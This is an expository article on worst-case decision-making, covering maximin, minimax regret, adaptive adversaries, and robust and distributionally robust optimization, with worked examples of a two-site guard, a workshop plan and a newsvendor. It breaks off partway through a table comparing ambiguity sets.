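# Worst-case robust optimization and robust reinforcement learning against adaptive adversaries

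## What is a worst-case policy, and what makes an opponent adaptive?

Worst-case optimization means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald brought the idea into decision theory between 1939 and 1950, adapting it from John von Neumann's theory of games. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have since built fields on it, including robust optimization, which applies it to single decisions such as a production plan, and robust reinforcement learning, which applies it to software agents that learn by trial and error to make long sequences of decisions.

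The usual alternative to planning for the worst case is to tune for the average. That works well when the future resembles the data, but it can fail badly when an adversary is studying the decision-maker for weaknesses. Planning for the worst case protects against that adversary, but it usually lowers performance when there is no adversary. A small example shows both effects.

### A guard with two sites

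A guard can protect one of two sites each night. The large site holds goods worth 10, and the small site holds goods worth 6. Every night an attacker raids one site. If the guard is there, the attacker gets nothing; otherwise the attacker takes everything there.

| Guard's loss | Attack on the large site | Attack on the small site |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the large site | 0 | 6 |
| Guard at the small site | 10 | 0 |

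A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation the decision-maker can face. The guard's situation is the same each night, so a policy here is a choice of site or a probability for each site. A *reward* is a number that scores the result. In this example it is easier to count losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. An *expected value* is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

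In the guard's records, 30% of past attacks hit the large site. If that pattern holds, guarding the small site loses an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 a night, and guarding the large site loses 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. So the expected-value policy, which has the best average under an assumed probability distribution, is to guard the small site every night.

The weakness is the 30%, which describes attackers who did not know where the guard would be. An attacker who does know will attack the large site, which is unguarded every night, and the guard's loss will rise from 3 to 10.

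### Maximin and minimax regret

Wald's rule needs no probabilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets it out with three ingredients: a set $C$ of available choices, a set $S$ of *states of nature* (the ways the world might turn out to be), and a function $w(c,s)$ that gives the welfare from choice $c$ in state $s$. Someone with a credible probability distribution over $S$ can maximize the average of $w$. Someone without one can use *maximin*:

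$$\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{s \in S} \; w(c,s)$$

The worst-case rule selects the choice whose lowest welfare across the states in $S$ is highest. If outcomes are measured as losses instead of welfare, the same rule is called minimax. In robust optimization, $S$ is called the uncertainty set.

For the guard, the unknown state is the site under attack. If the guard must pick one site and stay there, the large site has a worst loss of 6 and the small site a worst loss of 10, so maximin picks the large site. But the guard can do better by randomizing. Suppose the guard stands at the large site with probability $p$. An attack on the large site then costs $10(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on the small site costs $6p$. Raising $p$ shrinks the one and grows the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

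$$10(1-p) = 6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.625$$

That point is the guard's worst-case policy, and its average loss is 3.75 whichever site the attacker hits. It therefore also loses 3.75 against the old attackers with their 30% habit, where the expected-value policy loses only 3. The difference of 0.75 a night is the *price of robustness*, the extra loss from using the worst-case policy in ordinary conditions.

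There is a second well-known worst-case rule, which goes back, according to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book. *Regret* is the gap between what a choice yields in some state and what the best choice for that state would have yielded. *Minimax regret* picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest:

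$$\min_{c \in C} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big]$$

People often confuse maximin with minimax regret. As Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, the two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state. This holds in the two-site example, where a guard with perfect foresight always loses zero. Suppose instead that an attack on the large site does damage of 4 even when the guard is there. The maximin guard now spends five nights in six at the large site, and the worst average loss is 5. Regret excludes the 4, because no choice of post could have prevented it. Guarding the wrong site then adds 6 to the loss whichever site is attacked, so the minimax-regret guard splits the nights evenly and accepts a worst average loss of 7.

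Minimax regret also has an odd property, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954: removing an option that the rule did not select can change which of the remaining options it selects. Manski is not much troubled by this, because when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other choice does at least as well in every state and better in some. Most work on adversaries uses maximin, though, where the interesting complications come from the opponent.

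### Who moves first, and who sees what

The guard and the attacker are playing a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With fixed choices, the outcome depends on the order of moves. If the attacker sees where the guard stands before striking, the guard loses at least 6. If the guard sees the attacker coming, the loss is zero. If neither sees the other, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the guard is at the large site, the attacker prefers the small one, so the guard wants to move there, which sends the attacker back to the large one. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same thing in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* for a network with two attack routes and a single perfect sensor.

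Randomizing stops the cycle. If the attacker hits the large site with probability 0.375 and the small site otherwise, a guard at the small site loses 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 on average, and a guard at the large site loses 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. The attacker can therefore guarantee an average gain of 3.75, and the guard can also randomize to hold the average loss to 3.75. This pair of mixes is a *saddle point*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its mix while the other keeps its own. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) uses a form of the minimax theorem that covers every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many fixed strategies. In every such game, once both sides may randomize, the lowest average loss the guard can guarantee equals the highest average gain the attacker can guarantee, and this number is called the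 *value* of the game.

The benefit of randomizing depends on hiding the draw from the attacker. Lin and colleagues compare three arrangements: both sides move at once, the attacker sees the actual placement of the sensors, or the attacker sees only the probabilities the defender uses to draw the placement. When the attacker sees the actual placement, randomizing cannot beat the best fixed placement, because its result is an average of the results of the fixed placements. The guard does worse by randomizing in full view of the attacker. Following the 0.625 mix loses 6 on nights at the large site and 10 on the others, or 7.5 on average, while always staying at the large site loses only 6.

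Lin and colleagues also prove that revealing the odds, by contrast, does not hurt the defender in a zero-sum game. Odds are hard to keep secret, because a defender has to choose an action every day and an attacker who watches for long enough can estimate them from how often each action is taken. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives this as the standard reason for modelling the defender as committed to a mix that the attacker knows. Patrol planners have used this model, and the deployments in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) include canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and US Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

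In the two-site game, 0.625 is the right mix whether or not anyone is watching, so the guard doesn't need to know. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends this to a class of games that need not be zero-sum, provided any part of a permitted patrol is itself a permitted patrol. In those games, the defender's best mix when watched is also an equilibrium mix when no one is watching.

### Nature, oblivious adversaries and adaptive adversaries

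Maximin treats every source of uncertainty as if it were hostile. Real sources differ, and the difference decides whether the caution is worth anything.

*Nature* is indifferent to the policy. Storms do not become more frequent because a town has built a low sea wall. An *oblivious adversary*, however hostile, fixes its moves in advance and does not revise them in response to what the decision-maker does, like a burglar who draws up a list of targets and works through it. An *adaptive adversary* chooses its moves to hurt the policy after seeing the policy or its past actions, like a burglar who watches the guard before deciding when to break in.

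*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) formally distinguishes oblivious from adaptive adversaries for a player who acts over many rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, the player's loss in round $t$ depends only on the action in that round, whereas against an adaptive adversary it can depend on the player's whole sequence of actions up to that point. Both kinds of adversary may be malicious and have unlimited computing power. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious case and competition with other agents in the stock market as an example of the adaptive case.

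The distinction also changes how to test a policy. Suppose the guard stands at the large site for 100 nights and an adaptive attacker hits the small site every time, for a total loss of 600. A guard posted at the small site would have drawn the attacker to the large one and lost 1,000. The ordinary measure of regret in online learning (the study of algorithms that learn round by round) does not account for this change in the attacker's behavior. It assumes the same recorded attacks on the small site, under which a guard posted there would have lost nothing, and so puts the first guard's regret at 600.

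Arora and colleagues therefore propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with the loss the player would have suffered under some other fixed course of action, had the adversary reacted to that instead. By this measure, the guard would have done no better by staying at the small site. The researchers also prove that no player can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an adversary that remembers the player's first action. If that action was a particular one, the adversary imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does.

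The player can do better if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The player can then repeat one action for a batch of more than $m$ rounds, so that the adversary eventually reacts to that action alone, and learn from the average loss over the batch. For a player choosing among a fixed list of actions over $T$ rounds, Arora and colleagues get policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the regret per round shrinks toward zero. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same kind of assumption for opponents that react to the learner's last $m$ policies instead of its last $m$ actions.

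### How often must the attacker adapt?

The guard has two candidate policies. Always standing at the small site loses 3 a night against attackers with the old 30% habit and 10 against an adaptive attacker. The 0.625 mix loses 3.75 a night against either. Which policy has the better average depends on how often the adaptive attacker appears.

Let $q$ be the share of nights with an adaptive attacker. Call the worst-case policy's disadvantage on ordinary nights its *natural loss*, and its advantage on the other nights its *gain under attack*. The worst-case policy comes out ahead when $q$ times the gain exceeds $(1-q)$ times the natural loss. The two policies tie at the *break-even frequency*:

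$$q^* = \frac{\text{natural loss}}{\text{natural loss} + \text{gain under attack}}$$

Here the natural loss is 3.75 − 3 = 0.75 and the gain under attack is 10 − 3.75 = 6.25, so $q^*$ is 0.75 / 7, or about 11%. If the adaptive attacker comes on 5% of nights, the expected-value policy loses 3.35 on average, which is less than the worst-case policy's 3.75, but at 20% it loses 4.4.

In this example, the guard can't do better with a compromise, such as a 0.3 chance of standing at the large site. For any given $q$, the average loss changes linearly with $p$ between the two policies, so one of those policies is at least as good as every compromise between them.

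Only the ratio of the two quantities matters. A policy that loses little when there is no attack and saves a lot when there is one is worth having even if attacks are rare, while one that loses as much as it saves breaks even when attacks come on half of all occasions. The formula treats $q$ as fixed, which favors the expected-value policy. A site left empty every night may well attract an attacker who watches, and then $q$ rises because of the guard's choice.

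### Is maximin too pessimistic?

The main objection to maximin is that it takes no account of probability. A one-in-a-billion disaster counts as much as one that happens every week. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions if taken literally in daily life, such as refusing to fly to another city for a better job because the plane might crash. Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can make evidence worthless. Manski's 2019 paper confirms this for one important case. When a planner must choose between two treatments using data from a randomized trial, the maximin choice does not depend on the data. Wald himself claimed only that the rule seemed reasonable when a prior probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

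The objection seems right when the threat is natural, at least where decent frequency data exist. If lightning threatens the two sites and strikes the large one 30% of the time, the worst-case guard gives up an average of 0.75 a night to protect against a threat that responds to the duty roster, which lightning does not.

Against an adaptive opponent, the probability of the worst case depends on the decision. Once the guard settles on the small site, the chance of an attack on the large site rises from 30% to close to 100%. If we calculate expected loss using the probabilities each policy would actually bring about, we get 10 for the small site, 6 for the large site and 3.75 for the mix, so the mix is best. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the odds and responds perfectly, averaging over these probabilities gives the same answer as worst-case planning.

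That reply depends on describing the opponent accurately. The difference between 10 and 3.75 is the *exploitability* of always guarding the small site, meaning what a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game. The guard loses any of that difference only if the attacker notices the pattern and can act on it. The attacker must also want to cause the loss the guard fears. An attacker who watches the guard carefully but cares only about some papers kept at the small site will attack there whatever the guard does. Against this attacker, the guard loses 3.75 a night with the worst-case mix and nothing by always guarding the small site.

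## How does robust optimization guard a single decision, and at what price?

Robust optimization looks for the best decision that stays within the problem's limits in every case in the uncertainty set. Much of the field grew out of the *linear program*, a problem whose goal and limits are expressed as weighted sums of the quantities the planner controls.

Suppose a workshop has 420 machine-hours next month and can make three products. A unit of any product normally takes one hour. Product A earns a profit of 10 a unit, B earns 9 and C earns 8. The workshop has to promise quantities to its customers now, and it can't exceed its hours. If every unit takes one hour, it should promise 420 units of A, for a profit of 4,200. But any of the products may need as much as 1.5 hours a unit, and if A does, 420 units would take 630 hours.

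Write $x_j$ for the quantity of product $j$, $a_j$ for the hours each unit takes and $b$ for the hours available. The ordinary constraint is $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$. The *robust counterpart* demands that the same constraint hold for every $a$ in the uncertainty set $U$:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j \le b \;\; \text{for all } a \in U \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{a \in U} \sum_j a_j x_j \le b$$

The left-hand version may contain infinitely many constraints, while the right-hand version has only one, with a maximization inside it. Most of the mathematics of the field aims to remove that maximization. Uncertainty about profits or costs can also be handled as a constraint. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) note in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that the planner can add a variable $t$, require that the cost stay below $t$ for every value in the set, and then minimize $t$.

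### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

The shape of the uncertainty set determines how cautious the plan is and how hard it is to compute. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (Goerigk and Schöbel, 2015) traces the idea to Allen Soyster, who in 1973 let each column of coefficients in a linear program vary independently within its own set. If each set is an interval from $\hat a_j - d_j$ to $\hat a_j + d_j$, where $\hat a_j$ is the normal value and $d_j$ the largest deviation, the intervals together form a box. In the worst case, every coefficient is at its upper limit, so the constraint becomes $\sum_j (\hat a_j + d_j) x_j \le b$. The workshop would assume 1.5 hours for everything and promise 280 units of A, for a profit of 2,800.

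That degree of caution makes sense for a bridge or a nuclear power plant, as Goerigk and Schöbel say, but not for a railway timetable. A timetable that held in every scenario would need so much slack that nobody could use it.

In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, along with Laurent El Ghaoui and others, turned Soyster's idea into a general theory. One of the sets they studied was an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners of the box, where everything goes wrong at once:

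$$\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{a_j - \hat a_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2} \le \Omega \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_j \hat a_j x_j + \Omega \sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 x_j^2} \le b$$

Here $\sigma_j$ sets the scale of the deviation in coefficient $j$, and $\Omega$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root makes the problem nonlinear, but standard convex solvers can still handle it efficiently.

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim kept the problem linear. They reasoned that the coefficients in one constraint are unlikely all to reach their worst values together, so they protected the plan against every case in which at most $\Gamma$ of them deviate. $\Gamma$ is called the *budget of uncertainty*. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives no protection, and setting it to the number of coefficients gives Soyster's plan.

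A workshop plan of 120 units of each product normally needs 360 hours. Soyster's box adds a reserve of 180 hours, an ellipsoid with $\sigma_j = 0.5$ and $\Omega = 1$ adds about 104, and a budget of $\Gamma = 1$ adds 60. The plan fits into 420 hours only with the budget of $\Gamma = 1$.

### Deriving the budgeted constraint

Suppose an opponent sees the plan $x$ and can then raise the coefficients. Let $z_j$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the deviation $d_j$ that the opponent adds to coefficient $j$, with $\sum_j z_j \le \Gamma$. The damage is $\sum_j d_j x_j z_j$, which is greatest when the opponent adds the full deviation to the $\Gamma$ coefficients with the largest values of $d_j x_j$. Writing one constraint for every subset of $\Gamma$ coefficients would take more than $10^{40}$ constraints with 200 coefficients and $\Gamma = 37$.

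*Duality* gives a shorter route. Choose a number $\lambda \ge 0$ and numbers $\mu_j \ge 0$ such that $\lambda + \mu_j \ge d_j x_j$ for every $j$. Then, whatever the opponent does,

$$\sum_j d_j x_j z_j \;\le\; \sum_j (\lambda + \mu_j) z_j \;\le\; \Gamma \lambda + \sum_j \mu_j$$

So the right-hand side is a safe reserve. It is also no bigger than it has to be: if $\lambda$ is the $\Gamma$-th largest value of $d_j x_j$, and $\mu_j$ is whatever part of $d_j x_j$ exceeds $\lambda$, the right-hand side equals the opponent's best attack exactly. The budgeted counterpart of the constraint is therefore

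$$\sum_j \hat a_j x_j + \Gamma \lambda + \sum_j \mu_j \le b, \qquad \lambda + \mu_j \ge d_j x_j, \qquad \lambda, \mu_j \ge 0$$

Everything in it is linear, and the solver picks $\lambda$ and the $\mu_j$ along with the plan. For the workshop, where $d_j = 0.5$, the best plans are:

| $\Gamma$ | Quantities promised | Hours in reserve | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 of A | 0 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 120 each of A, B and C | 60 | 3,240 |
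| 2 | 105 each of A, B and C | 105 | 2,835 |
| 3 | 280 of A | 140 | 2,800 |

Protecting against one slow product costs 960, while extending that protection from two slow products to three costs only 35. An opponent who can slow down one product does less damage if the workshop spreads its work over three. Once the opponent can slow down all three, spreading the work no longer helps, and the workshop goes back to making only A.

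### What Bertsimas and Sim measured

Giving up a third of the profit for full protection is a lot, but the workshop has only three coefficients, and each can move by half its value. Bertsimas and Sim tested a larger problem with smaller errors. A planner chooses from 200 items to maximize the total value of a load with a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has a nominal weight between 20 and 29, and its true weight may differ by up to 10%. With no protection, the best load is worth 5,592.

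| $\Gamma$ | Value of the load | Loss in value | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 5,585 | 0.13% | 44.9% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | 0.57% |
| 82.0 | 5,408 | 3.29% | 0.0000005% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

With a fractional $\Gamma$, one further item may deviate part of the way. Giving up 1.54% of the value makes it nearly certain that the load stays within the weight limit. The loss is this small because independent errors partly cancel. The typical error in a sum of $n$ independent terms grows like $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$, so a budget of 36.8, about 2.6 times the square root of 200, covers nearly all the error likely to arise by chance.

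The bound assumes that the weights deviate independently and symmetrically, which is reasonable for weighing errors but not for a supplier who deliberately ships heavy goods. Against such a supplier, the plan with $\Gamma = 36.8$ still holds as long as no more than 36 items are overweight, whichever ones the supplier picks. If more are overweight, the 0.57% bound doesn't apply. The planner therefore has to set $\Gamma$ according to how many coefficients a hostile opponent can change, and the loss in objective value may be closer to 5.5% than to 1.54%.

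Robust plans can also hold up better when the assumed probabilities are slightly wrong. Bertsimas and colleagues divided an investment among ten risky assets and cash, using 300 months of past returns and trading off the expected return against the chance of losing money. They compared exact solutions with portfolios built from three kinds of uncertainty set. When the past data described the future perfectly, the exact solutions were better, but only by about 2 to 3% in the chance of a loss. Bertsimas and colleagues then multiplied every return in the data by a random factor between 0.98 and 1.02. At each of the eight return levels they tried, at least one of the robust portfolios now beat the exact one. The budgeted portfolios barely changed, though they had looked overcautious on the original data. This was a single random trial, which the researchers describe as typical, and the noise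 was not aimed at anyone's portfolio. (Treating the probability distribution itself as uncertain is a different method, distributionally robust optimization.)

### Letting some decisions wait

The derivation used an opponent to find the worst case, but the same guarantee holds against a real one. The planner fixes $x$, and the constraint must then hold for every $a$ in the uncertainty set, including the one an adversary who has read the plan would choose. A static robust solution therefore already protects against an adversary who moves second with full knowledge, as long as that adversary can only choose $a$ from the set.

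Assuming this order of moves is often too pessimistic. Suppose the workshop could wait to take orders until it knew how long each product takes. If A were slow, it would make 420 units of B and earn 3,780, compared with the 3,240 that the static plan guarantees. If A and B were both slow, it would make C and earn 3,360, compared with a guaranteed 2,835. If nothing were slow, it would earn the full 4,200, so its protection would cost nothing in ordinary conditions.

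Real problems usually mix the two kinds of decision. *Adjustable robust optimization*, which Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced in 2004, separates *here-and-now* variables $x$, which the planner must fix in advance, from *wait-and-see* variables $y$, which can respond once the uncertain values $u$ are known. For a cost $f$, the problem has three moves:

$$\min_x \; \max_{u \in U} \; \min_y \; f(x, y, u)$$

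Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, measured how much the third move is worth. They modelled a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate, using a simulator and cost functions from the chemical company BASF. The sizes of the column and its heat exchangers are here-and-now decisions. The heating and the *reflux ratio*, the amount of condensed vapor returned to the column divided by the amount drawn off, are wait-and-see decisions. The researchers combined uncertainty in the load, the feed composition and a factor in the thermodynamic model into 28 scenarios.

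Each approach produced a range of designs, from columns that are cheap to build to columns that are cheap to run. The costs below are relative to the highest cost among the nominal designs, and the robust designs' operating costs are for the worst scenario.

| Approach | Investment cost | Operating cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal conditions only | 0.339–1.0 | 0.902–1.0 |
| Robust, adjustable controls | 0.387–0.969 | 0.945–1.052 |
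| Robust, fixed controls | 0.504–0.740 | 1.253–1.459 |

Even the most economical robust column costs 39% more to run than the most economical nominal one if the controls are fixed, but the difference is about 5% in the worst scenario if they are adjustable. In nominal conditions, operators can retune the controls, which reduces the price of robustness to zero for high-investment designs. At lower investment, retuning can't fully make up for a column that is the wrong size for nominal conditions. The cheapest column that can handle every scenario also costs about 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal one.

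The nominal designs were fragile. Schwientek and colleagues took five of them and retuned the controls for each of the 28 scenarios. Each design stayed within its limits and planned costs in only 11 to 13 scenarios.

Adjustable problems are harder to solve because the plan must include a separate response for each scenario. Schwientek and colleagues first found the best design for the nominal scenario alone. They then retuned it for each of the 28 scenarios, added the most damaging ones to the problem and solved it again, repeating until no scenario did worse than the plan allowed for. Only about a fifth of the scenarios mattered, and the method cut computing time by 79 to 96% across four versions of the uncertainty set.

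Waiting helps only if the planner sees the disturbance in time and can still respond. An opponent who can act after the planner's last adjustment regains the advantage of moving second. When disturbances and responses alternate over many periods, the planner must plan a sequence of decisions.

### Dividing a budget between chance and an opponent

Worst-case and average-case planning can also allocate the same budget differently. In *Nature plays with dice* (2009), Golany, Kaplan and colleagues divide a limited defensive resource among several sites, first against a chance hazard such as an earthquake and then against a strategic attacker. They assume that each unit of resource reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. The best policy against the hazard is to concentrate the resource on the sites where it has the highest impact. The best policy against the attacker is to spread it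 to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy divides the budget proportionally, as is common in practice.

Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the formulas. Let $b_i$ be the damage at site $i$ without protection, $a_i$ the reduction per unit of resource, and $\pi_i$ the probability that a natural hazard strikes there. Against chance, the defender ranks the sites by $\pi_i a_i$ and protects each one fully before moving to the next, until the money runs out. Against an attacker, the defender levels the damage down to a common ceiling $\theta$:

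$$x_i = \max\left\{0, \frac{b_i - \theta}{a_i}\right\}, \qquad \sum_i x_i = C$$

where $C$ is the total budget. Sites whose damage is already below $\theta$ get nothing.

For example, floods threaten three sites with possible damage of 10, 9 and 8, and strike them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. There are nine units of resource, each of which prevents one unit of damage.

| Allocation to the three sites | Average loss to floods | Loss to an attacker |
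|---|---|---|
| Best against floods: 0, 1, 8 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Best against an attacker: 4, 3, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| In proportion to damage: 3.3, 3, 2.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Planning for an attacker when the threat is a flood wastes 1.6, and planning for a flood when there is an attacker wastes 4. By the formula for the break-even frequency, planning for an attacker gives the better average once attackers account for about 29% of events. Unlike the guard with two sites, this defender does not need to randomize or keep the allocation secret, because a divisible budget can protect all the sites at once and the attacker gains nothing by seeing the division.

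Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, calculated both errors with American data. They divided the $675 million in federal urban security grants for 2004 among 47 urban areas, with estimated property losses ranging from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. In their model, a strategic attacker sees the defenses and hits the area with the largest expected loss, while a non-strategic attacker follows fixed probabilities. In one case, the non-strategic attacker hits only New York or Chicago, with equal probability.

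The plan for a non-strategic attacker spends everything on New York and Chicago, for an expected loss of $7.5 million. A strategic attacker would instead hit undefended San Francisco and cause a loss of $57 million. The plan for a strategic attacker covers six cities and holds the expected loss to $20.9 million against either kind. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker therefore costs $13.4 million, while wrongly assuming a non-strategic one costs $36.1 million, so the plan for a strategic attacker has the lower expected loss when the chance of facing one exceeds 27%. If both kinds were known to be equally likely, a compromise plan could reduce the expected loss only slightly, to $20.5 million.

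Shan and Zhuang tried twelve combinations of attack pattern and cost-effectiveness at this budget, and the break-even frequency never exceeded 27%. With budgets between zero and $2 billion it stayed below 42%, though they acknowledge it can exceed 50% in extreme cases. Like the guard's calculation, this one takes the mix of attackers as given. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to fixed attack probabilities because terrorists can research their options before choosing one.

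How far the two plans differ also depends on how much good each additional dollar does. In the model of Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, the hundredth dollar at a site does as much good as the first, which favors all-or-nothing spending against random threats. Shan and Zhuang assume diminishing returns, which make it worth spreading the money even against random threats. When their non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the two plans are identical, so preparing for a strategic attacker does not weaken the defense against the non-strategic one.

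## How does distributionally robust optimization sit between the average and the worst case?

The guard's records put 30% of attacks at the large site. The expected-value policy trusts that figure completely, and the worst-case policy ignores it. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) treats it as roughly right. The planner draws up an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every probability distribution that might be the true one, and picks the decision whose highest expected loss over that set is lowest:

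$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$$

Here $\ell(x,Z)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the uncertain quantity is $Z$. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that expected-value optimization and robust optimization are both special cases. If the set $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution, the problem is expected-value optimization. If it contains every distribution over the possible values, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst value, and the problem is robust optimization. A set of intermediate size gives a problem between the two.

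### Scarf's newsvendor

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor, who must order stock before knowing the demand $D$ and knows only its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs $u$ and each unsold unit costs $o$. For an order $y$, the cost is

$$\frac{u+o}{2}\,|D-y| + \frac{u-o}{2}\,(D-y)$$

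The average of $|D-y|$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2}$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Putting that bound into the formula and minimizing over $y$ gives the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost:

$$y^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{u}{o}} - \sqrt{\frac{o}{u}}\right)$$

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20, $u=4$ and $o=1$, the vendor orders 115 and pays at most 40 on average. The average cost is exactly 40 if demand is 90 on 80% of days and 140 on the rest, so the bound is exact. If demand follows a bell curve instead, the best order is about 117, and ordering 115 raises the average cost only from 28.0 to 28.1.

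But no real product sells either exactly 90 or exactly 140 copies every day, and a vendor with years of records could rule that distribution out. According to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers moved beyond sets built from *moments* (quantities such as the mean and variance) because these sets always include some implausible distributions. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so the implausible ones remain however much data the planner has.

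### Sets drawn around the data

The alternative is to start from the recorded distribution $q$ and include everything close to it. One measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p_s \log\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

The ambiguity set contains every $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,q) \le \rho$, where $\rho$ is the *radius*. For the guard, a radius of 0.05 allows the share of attacks on the large site to be anywhere from 16% to 45%. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (Kocuk, 2020) shows that the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/q_{\min})$, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest recorded probability. With 100 equally likely records, this limit is about 4.6, so raising $\rho$ from 0 to 4.6 takes the planner from the plain average to the single worst record. KL is one of the *$\phi$-divergences*,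 a family of measures that *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines by choosing different functions $\phi$ of the ratio $p_s/q_s$.

A KL set can only reweight what is already in the data. If nobody has ever attacked a third site, its probability stays at zero however large the radius. The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this by measuring how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving each of 100 demand records by one unit counts the same as moving one record by 100 units, and the records can land on unseen values. If the limit on movement applies to each record separately, the worst case consists of slightly altered data points, like the *adversarial examples* that attackers use to fool image classifiers.

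### From a worst distribution to a penalty

The inner maximization looks hard, since it searches over all the distributions in the set. Duality reduces it to a search over one number. Let $H_s$ be the loss in outcome $s$, and take any $\beta > 0$. For every $p$ in the KL set,

$$\sum_s p_s H_s \;\le\; \sum_s p_s H_s + \beta\big(\rho - D(p\,\|\,q)\big)$$

because the bracket can't be negative. The right-hand side is largest when $p_s$ is proportional to $q_s e^{H_s/\beta}$, so the worst distribution shifts probability toward costly outcomes exponentially. Substituting that $p$ and choosing the best $\beta$ gives the exact worst case:

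$$\max_{D(p\|q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_p[H] \;=\; \min_{\beta>0}\;\Big\{\beta\rho + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{H/\beta}\big]\Big\}$$

Kocuk derives an equivalent dual that a commercial solver can handle together with the outer decision. For a guard who always stands at the small site, with $\rho = 0.05$, the best $\beta$ is about 15.5 and the formula gives a loss of 4.5, which is the loss when 45% of attacks hit the large site.

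When $\rho$ is small, $\beta$ is large, and the logarithm is close to $\mathbb{E}_q[H]/\beta + \mathrm{Var}_q(H)/(2\beta^2)$. Minimizing over $\beta$ then leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[H] + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_q(H)}$$

For the guard this gives 4.45, close to the exact 4.5.

Now suppose a planner has to choose between two options. Option A costs 10 on average with a standard deviation of 4, and option B costs 10.5 with a standard deviation of 1. At $\rho = 0.05$ the robust scores are

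$$A:\; 10 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 16} \approx 11.3 \qquad\qquad B:\; 10.5 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 1} \approx 10.8$$

The planner chooses B, whose average loss is 0.5 higher than A's if the data are right. It would choose A only if $\rho$ were below about 0.014.

This score has the form of *regularization*, in which training minimizes a model's average error plus a penalty. Wasserstein sets also lead to a penalty. If a linear model's loss changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in its prediction, then moving the inputs by an average distance $\varepsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the model's weights, which is one of the most common regularization penalties.

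### The frontier, and which kind of robustness

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that the penalty should be treated as a goal in its own right. They prove that it equals the *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which expected cost rises as the worst distribution in the set moves away from the data. Varying the radius therefore gives a frontier of decisions that trade average cost against sensitivity. This frontier is nearly *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that hardly any other decision improves one without worsening the other.

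What counts as sensitivity depends on the set:

| Ambiguity set | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| KL and other smooth divergences | Standard deviation of the cost |
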